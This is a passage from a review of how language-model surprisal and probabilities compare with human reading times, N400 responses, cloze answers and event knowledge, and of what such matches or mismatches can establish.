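Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorize sequences and details from far more text than anyone could read. After "Elvis", a model can give "Presley" a probability near 1. Many readers could predict "Presley" too, so this example doesn't require superhuman knowledge. Oh and Schuler also mention evidence that names take longer to process because they bring many associations to mind. A reader could therefore expect "Presley" as strongly as the model does and still slow down. In that case, surprisal would be a poor measure of effort even though the model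 and the reader had similar expectations.

The amount of training also matters. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), a follow-up, varied both model size and training data. Most models of ordinary size fitted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, about 1% of the estimated 180 billion in OPT's training data. With further training, they became better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times.

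This helps reconcile the earlier and later studies. Small models with little training have not reached the turning point, so they match readers more closely as they improve. The follow-up attributes the poor fit of large models mainly to the amount of training data, although a model also needs a certain size to capture human expectations at all.

A more specific explanation is word frequency. Large models may improve most on rare nouns and adjectives, which smaller models have too little capacity to learn well. Readers are slow on rare words, so a small model's high surprisal on those words would match reading times better. *Frequency explains the inverse correlation* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) supports this account. The account is also compatible with memorization, because additional memory should help most with rare words.

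Another possibility is data leakage, meaning that the test texts are also in the training data. Shain and colleagues raised this possibility for GPT-3, but a 2025 paper by Oh, Zhu and Schuler, *The inverse scaling effect*, rejects leakage as the cause of the general pattern.

### Larger models come closer to cloze answers

Jacobs and Grobol found the opposite effect of size when they compared Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with Peelle and colleagues' cloze norms. The correlation between the models' and people's word rankings generally rose with size, peaking at about 0.48 for a version with 2.8 billion parameters. Removing duplicate texts from the training data also improved the match, while very long training eventually reduced it.

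The sentence about the man who feared encountering bees shows the change. The top five predictions of the model with 160 million parameters included "swarm", "bee", "new" and "pest". The larger model replaced "new" and "pest" with "colony" and what was probably the beginning of "wasp". People's top five were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". "Colony" is sensible but is not among those five, so a reasonable change does not always bring the model's list closer to people's.

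The best model's probabilities were still far from the human ones. The model typically gave a probability of only about 0.25 to a word that three-quarters of people wrote. It was better at ranking cloze answers than at estimating how many people would write each one.

To see what changed with model size, Jacobs and Grobol estimated each word's probability from counts of sequences of up to five tokens in Wikipedia. The correlation between these estimates and Pythia's probabilities fell from 0.57 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 in the largest. The correlation between the estimates and people's answers was only 0.18. Larger models therefore depended less on short, familiar sequences, which moved them closer to the human answers.

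The evidence that larger models' answers are also closer in meaning to human answers is weaker. In one test, the researchers found each word's 20 nearest neighbors in meaning among the human answers and among a model's answers. The overlap between the two lists rose only from 48.7% for the smallest model compared to 49.8% for the largest.

Jacobs and Grobol suggest that cloze answers depend more on meaning and distant context, while reading depends more on local word patterns. That would explain why larger models match cloze better and reading times worse. But Nair and Oh's results on resolution suggest that cloze predicts reading poorly at least partly because the cloze data contain too few answers, so the two tasks may have more in common than the current data show.

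### Better prediction and closer resemblance

GPT-3 predicted the N400 better than any other model in *So Cloze yet so Far*, and better than cloze or similarity in *Strong Prediction*. But the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3 did in Shain and colleagues' data. Which of the two is more human-like therefore depends on the measure. Even for the N400 alone, larger models fit better across ordinary differences in predictability but worse when two nouns swap roles.

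The studies used different sentences, models and statistics, so their results can't be used to rank the three measures by how closely the probabilities resemble them. The papers also give conflicting advice on choosing a model. *So Cloze yet so Far* recommends surprisal from the best available models to researchers who want to control predictability in N400 experiments. Oh and Schuler warn researchers who study reading against choosing the largest model available and advise them to include a smaller one as a baseline.

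## What can a match or a mismatch with human data establish?

When a model's surprisal fits the N400 or reading times, researchers often want to conclude that the model knows how events usually go or that it predicts words the way people do. When the fit is poor, they may conclude that the model lacks some knowledge. The fit only shows how closely surprisal matches the measurements, so each of these conclusions needs a further assumption.

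### From a match to knowledge of events

People process "dirt" more easily than "table" in the mountain-biking story, apparently because they know something about mountain biking. Language models give "dirt" a higher probability than "table", but we can conclude that they too know something about mountain biking only if a model without such knowledge would probably not have shown the same preference.

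Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds of event knowledge after the result = odds before × P(result | event knowledge) / P(result | word association)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with event knowledge has a 0.9 chance of preferring "doctor" to "stamp" as the discoverer of a cure, and a model with only word associations has a 0.85 chance. The ratio is about 1.06, so someone who began by thinking the two accounts equally likely should now give event knowledge a probability of 51%, which is almost no change. Comparing "guest" with "medication" is a much better test, because the related word is impossible and the two accounts predict opposite results.

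| Result | Chance with event knowledge | Chance with word association | Ratio | Event knowledge, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "doctor" to "stamp" | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prefers "stamp" to "doctor" | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Prefers "guest" to "medication" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| Prefers "medication" to "guest" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |

Collecting more results of the first kind hardly helps. Even if ten such results were independent, together they would multiply the odds by only about 1.8. They would not be independent, because the same associations could produce all ten.

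A crossed design also rules out only the alternative explanations it was built to rule out. Word frequency is another possible explanation, and *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) shows how much it can matter. Models judged whether one statement follows from another. They tended to be right when word frequencies favored the correct answer, and made more errors when that cue was weak or misleading. This tendency was stronger in models given extra training on the task.

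The best reply is that event knowledge helps models do what they are trained to do, which is predict words. Kauf and colleagues point out that knowing about washing helps predict "hair" in the sentence about Donna and the shampoo, so a model could predict words well by building general representations of events. In the formula, this raises the odds before the result and leaves the ratio unchanged. Kauf and colleagues describe building such representations only as a possible strategy, and note that large models can also memorize many passages word for word.

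Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". For their tests, Kauf and colleagues define implicit event knowledge as a systematic preference for generating descriptions of plausible events over implausible ones. By that definition, a model that passes has event knowledge, even if its preference comes from association. But then saying that a model has event knowledge implies little about how it will handle new wordings, or sentences in which relatedness favors the wrong word. Most people would expect someone who knows what teachers do with laptops to handle both.

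### People write about the unusual

A model that learned its training text perfectly would reflect how often people write about events, which differs from how often the events happen. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call this reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, there were over 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

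Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People seldom say that a pencil is yellow, because listeners already assume it, but they do say when one is blue. People also prefer to write about what interests them, so they write more about murders than about breathing.

Text still contains indirect evidence of ordinary facts that people leave unstated. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. A system that learns more than raw counts could therefore recover some of these facts.

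In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They estimated from published statistics how often people do various things in a lifetime and compared these figures with the models' scores for verbs after openings such as "The person is". They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.94 for simple counts from web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

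The models improved on the counts by giving every action a score above zero and by coming closer to the real frequencies of blinking and eating. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. BERT's two most likely words after "The person" were "wins" and "died", at 11.4% each.

These scores don't show that BERT has false beliefs about how often people die. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, so "died" may be a good prediction of what comes next in such text. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores don't represent real-world frequency, but note that researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

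*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models that learn from images and captions, argues that some unstated facts are easy to learn because their parts are common. A model can learn "yellow" from other objects even if "green banana" is a more frequent phrase than "yellow banana". Relations in time are harder, because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam, and only about 0.2% of the training data expresses such relations. Text-only models don't have to recognize scenes, so the result applies to them only loosely.

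The effect of reporting bias should depend on which human measure a model is compared with. A plausibility rating is a judgment about the world, so a model that has learned what people write about will sometimes fail to match it. A cloze answer, however, is something people write. Jacobs and Grobol expected larger models to become better at capturing biases in what people produce, which might include a preference for the noteworthy. That preference could lead a model both to match cloze answers and to depart from plausibility ratings.

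### Test items in the training data

Researchers usually publish their materials so that others can repeat the experiment. Kauf and colleagues, for example, put all three of their sentence sets on GitHub. Developers collect training text from the web, so later models may have been trained on the items (data leakage, also called contamination).

Contamination can raise or lower a model's score, depending on what was published. A file that lists sentence openings with their most common human completions could teach a model the answers that a cloze comparison measures. A file of swapped pairs contains "The teacher bought the laptop" and its reverse equally often, so it should raise both probabilities and might not change which is higher. Papers that quote "The laptop bought the teacher" as an example could even make the impossible sentence more probable.

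There are several ways to check, each with a weakness:

- **Compare dates.** A model can't have seen items that appeared after its developers collected the training text. But many of these experiments are older than any of the models, including the 1983 one with the robin.
- **Search the training text.** This works only if the developers have released it, and an exact search misses paraphrases and retyped copies.
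- **Write new items with the same design.** A lower score on the new items suggests memorization, but only if they are equally difficult. Shivagunde and colleagues' enlarged role-reversal set was much less predictable than the original, even for people.
- **Remove the items and train again.** Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, notes that Oh, Zhu and Schuler did this with the texts from reading experiments before rejecting leakage as the reason larger models fit reading times worse. This is the most direct check, but it is impractical for the largest models.

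A model can also benefit from having seen a test's sentences in training, even if it never saw the test itself. Shwartz and Choi had models fill in missing colors in Wikipedia sentences, and BERT-large did slightly better than RoBERTa-large (56.4% against 55.4%). They expected this because BERT had already seen the sentences in training. But RoBERTa's training data also included Wikipedia, so exposure alone is a weak explanation for the difference. Finding a test sentence in the training data shows that contamination was possible, but it doesn't show how much the score changed as a result.

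### From a match to a shared mechanism

A stronger conclusion is that a model and a reader arrive at similar expectations by similar steps. A match supports this conclusion only if different steps would have led to noticeably different expectations.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this premise in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They compared three models of similar size (the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the smallest GPT-2 and the base version of RoBERTa) with Peelle and colleagues' cloze norms. They used the logit lens, which passes the numbers from an intermediate layer directly to the model's output step. This shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

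In all three models, the correlation with cloze probability was highest at the last layer, where Pythia had the highest value, 0.452. The final probabilities of Pythia and GPT-2 correlated at 0.92. But the models reached these results differently. In Pythia, the words that people had written gained probability gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 and RoBERTa the probabilities of those words changed sharply just before the output.

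In a second experiment, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used 2,398 openings from ordinary texts and counted how many of each layer's top ten predictions were real words. In Pythia, very few were real words at first. For a sentence about what Easter Island's ecosystem was suffering from, for example, most of the early predictions were strings of brackets and other symbols. The share of real words then rose quickly and leveled off around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, the share started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again. In GPT-2, it was fairly high throughout, apart from a dip just before the last layer.

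Some of these differences may come from the logit lens itself. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to produce them, while Pythia uses two separate tables. Pythia's early layers may contain useful information that its output table can't decode. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also suspect that the separate tables explain Pythia's unusual pattern. The correlations with cloze were only moderate, so none of the models matched people closely. Still, all three are transformers that learned to predict words from text. If models this similar can reach similar agreement with people through different steps, that agreement is weak evidence that the human brain follows the same steps as any of them.

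An error in the popular Natural Stories Corpus gives another reason for caution. In the original release, the self-paced reading times were misaligned by one position, so each time belonged to a neighboring word. Many studies had reported that surprisal predicted these times well before the maintainers announced the error in May 2025, so a good fit evidently didn't require matching each word with the right time. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that researchers should ask why the analyses worked at all, instead of only rerunning them. Part of the answer may be that difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next, and many analyses allow for this by including the surprisal of earlier words.

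### Does surprisal need a mechanism?

Defenders of surprisal theory can reply that they never claimed a shared mechanism. In a 2020 passage that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues quote, Futrell, Gibson and Levy made this defense. They call the theory "representation-agnostic" because a word's surprisal measures how much a reader has to revise an interpretation, whether that interpretation is a grammatical structure, a meaning or something else.

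Suppose a reader is considering many complete interpretations, each of which fixes the words of the sentence, and those in which the next word is "fell" have a total probability of 1/64. When "fell" appears, the reader rules out all the others. The remaining probabilities must add up to 1, so each becomes 64 times as large. The KL divergence between the new and old beliefs is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) over the remaining interpretations, weighted by their new probabilities. Every term is log₂ 64, so the divergence is 6 bits, which is also the surprisal of "fell". The result doesn't depend on how many interpretations remain or what they contain.

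This supports surprisal as a description of what readers compute. But if the same surprisal can come from any kind of representation, researchers can't tell from a match in surprisal whether a model represents events, grammatical structures or associations between words.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that representations still matter, because something has to produce the probabilities. They frame the dispute with David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves and why, what steps and representations it uses, and how it carries them out physically. Surprisal theory belongs to the first level, but a researcher who takes surprisal from GPT-2 also adopts GPT-2's way of calculating it. They recommend that researchers explain why their chosen model is a plausible model of a reader.

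Cotterell thinks this objection would count against any attempt to measure a theory at the first level, since every attempt has to use some particular method. He adds that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues don't define "black box" in a way that includes a transformer but excludes an explicit probabilistic grammar. That seems a fair criticism of their general argument, though it doesn't affect their experimental results.

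### Can some language model fit any pattern of difficulty?

Cotterell's own objection, published in July 2026, is more basic. He proves that, under mild conditions, for any pattern of processing difficulty there is a language model whose surprisal values fit it. So if researchers may choose any model, no reading experiment could count against the theory.

The proof includes a recipe for the model. If d is the difficulty of each word in a context, the model's probabilities are

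P(word | context) = 2^(−d(word)) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(−d) over all possible words (Cotterell uses powers of e, which changes only the units). Suppose only "butter" and "socks" can follow "He spread the warm bread with", and their difficulties are 1 and 3. The recipe gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and surprisals of 0.32 and 2.32 bits. The difference of 2 is the same as in the difficulties. If people instead found "butter" harder, the recipe would give "socks" a probability of 0.8, and the theory would fit just as well.

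The surprisals equal the difficulties minus a constant, which is 0.68 here and can differ between contexts. The proof therefore covers a version of surprisal theory in which each context has its own baseline difficulty. In real studies, the baseline comes from predictors such as word length, frequency and position, and can't take just any value. Cotterell acknowledges that a strictly proportional version of the theory would leave a gap in the proof.

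Cotterell argues that for about two decades researchers' choice of model has been constrained by an implicit assumption that the right model is the one that best captures the text people produce. This made the theory testable, because it implied that models that predict text better should also fit reading times better. The finding that large models fit reading times worse counts against the assumption. He allows that a different kind of text, such as conversation, might restore the expected pattern.

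*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the flexibility extends in practice. In a garden-path sentence, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers first settle on the wrong grammatical structure and slow down when it fails. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for three kinds of garden-path sentence, then tested it on sentences it had not seen. The figures are for the smallest version of GPT-2, one word after the point where the first interpretation fails.

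| Garden-path sentence | Share of human slowdown predicted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

The extra training also improved the fit to ordinary texts, although the model became worse at predicting words. Many psycholinguists had taken the original failure as evidence that surprisal can't explain garden-path effects, and this result undermines that argument. It also suggests that retraining could remove other failures.

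People read the verb more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", a difference that most researchers attribute to memory. After similar training on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of this difference, and its fit to ordinary texts mostly got worse. But Yoshida and colleagues left the surprisal of earlier words out of this test, so the comparison with the garden-path results is not exact.

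Defenders of the theory have two main replies. First, readers are rational but have limited memory and attention, so an imperfect model should fit their behavior better than a perfect one. Cotterell accepts this if researchers specify the limits in advance from independent evidence, since otherwise they could explain any misfit by inventing another limit. Second, no theory can be tested without additional assumptions. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration also predicts nothing until physicists add a law for a particular force, such as gravity. Cotterell answers that physicists fixed those laws in advance and used them to predict new facts, including the position of Neptune, whereas retraining a model on reading times only fits it to data it had already failed to predict.

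This objection applies less to most tests of event knowledge, because they use models trained on text rather than on N400s or plausibility ratings. It applies again when researchers try dozens of models and report the one that fits best. If researchers can use GPT-3 to model the reader in an N400 study and the smallest GPT-2 in a reading study, each match is weaker evidence than it would be if one model had to fit both.

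### From a failure to missing knowledge

The invented figures for "guest" and "medication" assumed that a model with event knowledge would prefer "guest" 90% of the time. But a word's probability also depends on relatedness and frequency, so a model could have the knowledge and still prefer "medication". Failure is weaker evidence against event knowledge when that knowledge affects the output less directly. Suppose a model with event knowledge prefers "guest" only 40% of the time, and a model with association alone still does so 10% of the time. Success would then raise the probability of event knowledge from 50% to 80%, while failure would lower it only to 40%.

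*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) makes a similar point by distinguishing competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly. Other failures reflect a real difference in competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract might have prevented it from speaking, but it still failed to learn the grammar.

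Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. His examples come from image recognition, but all three apply to word prediction.

Comparisons with human data are fairer when the model has human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifier, the changes needed to fool it also made the picture look more like a dog to people. Nair and Oh point out that language models have perfect access to the preceding text and draw on billions of training examples, which allows predictions that average readers can't make. They removed another such advantage in a test that limited GPT-2 to as many samples as a cloze task provides.

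People can be tested under the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers label a patch of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, which is less strange given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. A comparable experiment with sentences would ask people whether "guest" or "medication" is likelier to come next, instead of asking them to rate the finished sentence.

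A fair comparison between people and models can require different materials for each. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy collapses once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Machine accuracy also collapsed when researchers chose the pieces to suit machines. It had seemed to decline gradually only because the pieces had been chosen to suit people. Similarly, the related anomalies in DeLong's sentences are related to the word that people expect, such as "car". If a model predicts a different word, a fairer test would use anomalies related to that word.

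The distinction applies to people as well. The N400 is smaller for "bird" than for "tree" after "A robin is not a", but nobody concludes that people think a robin isn't a bird. Psychologists treat the N400 as one aspect of performance that doesn't reflect everything people know. By the same reasoning, BERT's preference for "bird" would not be enough to show that it lacks any representation of negation. But people can show what they know by rejecting the sentence afterwards. Researchers need comparable evidence from the model before they credit it with that knowledge.

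Human scores can also overstate human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. Kauf and colleagues' selection of participants may have inflated the human scores on the impossible swaps. In the EWoK test, a model loses points if it makes the same mistake as people about the bakery's direction.

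Performance limits do not excuse every failure. An unspecified limit can explain away any result, just as Cotterell's unspecified limits on rational readers can. Firestone asks researchers to identify the limit, remove it and test again. He describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted list of answers could explain this, so he treats it as a real difference in ability.

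By this standard, the failures of Falcon and MPT when asked about plausibility are not evidence of missing knowledge, because their sentence probabilities usually favored the plausible event. The failure on "guest" and "medication" is more serious because it appeared in the probabilities of all 40 models. But relatedness is an obvious possible explanation, and the directions Lepori and colleagues found in models' internal representations separated possible from impossible sentences even when the probabilities did not.

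### What does looking inside a model add?

If a probe can decode event information from a model's internal representations, the model's failure to match human data is weaker evidence that it lacks event knowledge. To support the claim that the model *uses* this knowledge, researchers also need evidence that the decoded information affects its predictions.

Changing the internal numbers can provide that evidence. If a direction in a layer encodes whether an event is possible and the model uses it, then shifting the numbers along that direction should change whether the model gives "guest" or "medication" the higher probability. The effect should extend to sentences that weren't used to find the direction, and it should be larger than that of an equally large random shift. The shift should also leave unrelated abilities, such as choosing the right verb form, mostly intact, because otherwise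 it may simply have damaged the model.

The experiments so far meet only some of these conditions. Ren and Wang compared the attention heads they selected with random heads, and this comparison is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to repetition priming. Lepori and colleagues added their directions without comparing them with random ones, so their evidence that the directions contain information about possibility is stronger than their evidence that the models use it when predicting words.

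Even a well-controlled intervention on a model shows only how that model works. To support a shared mechanism, researchers would need to find that the same effects can be separated in both people and the model. Older readers offer a possible comparison, since their N400 was smaller for expected words like "helmet" but did not distinguish "dirt" from "table". If switching off one component of a model removed its preference for "dirt" over "table" but left its preference for "helmet" intact, the two effects would be separable in both. That would be better evidence of a similar organization than another correlation with the N400, although different mechanisms could still produce the same separation.
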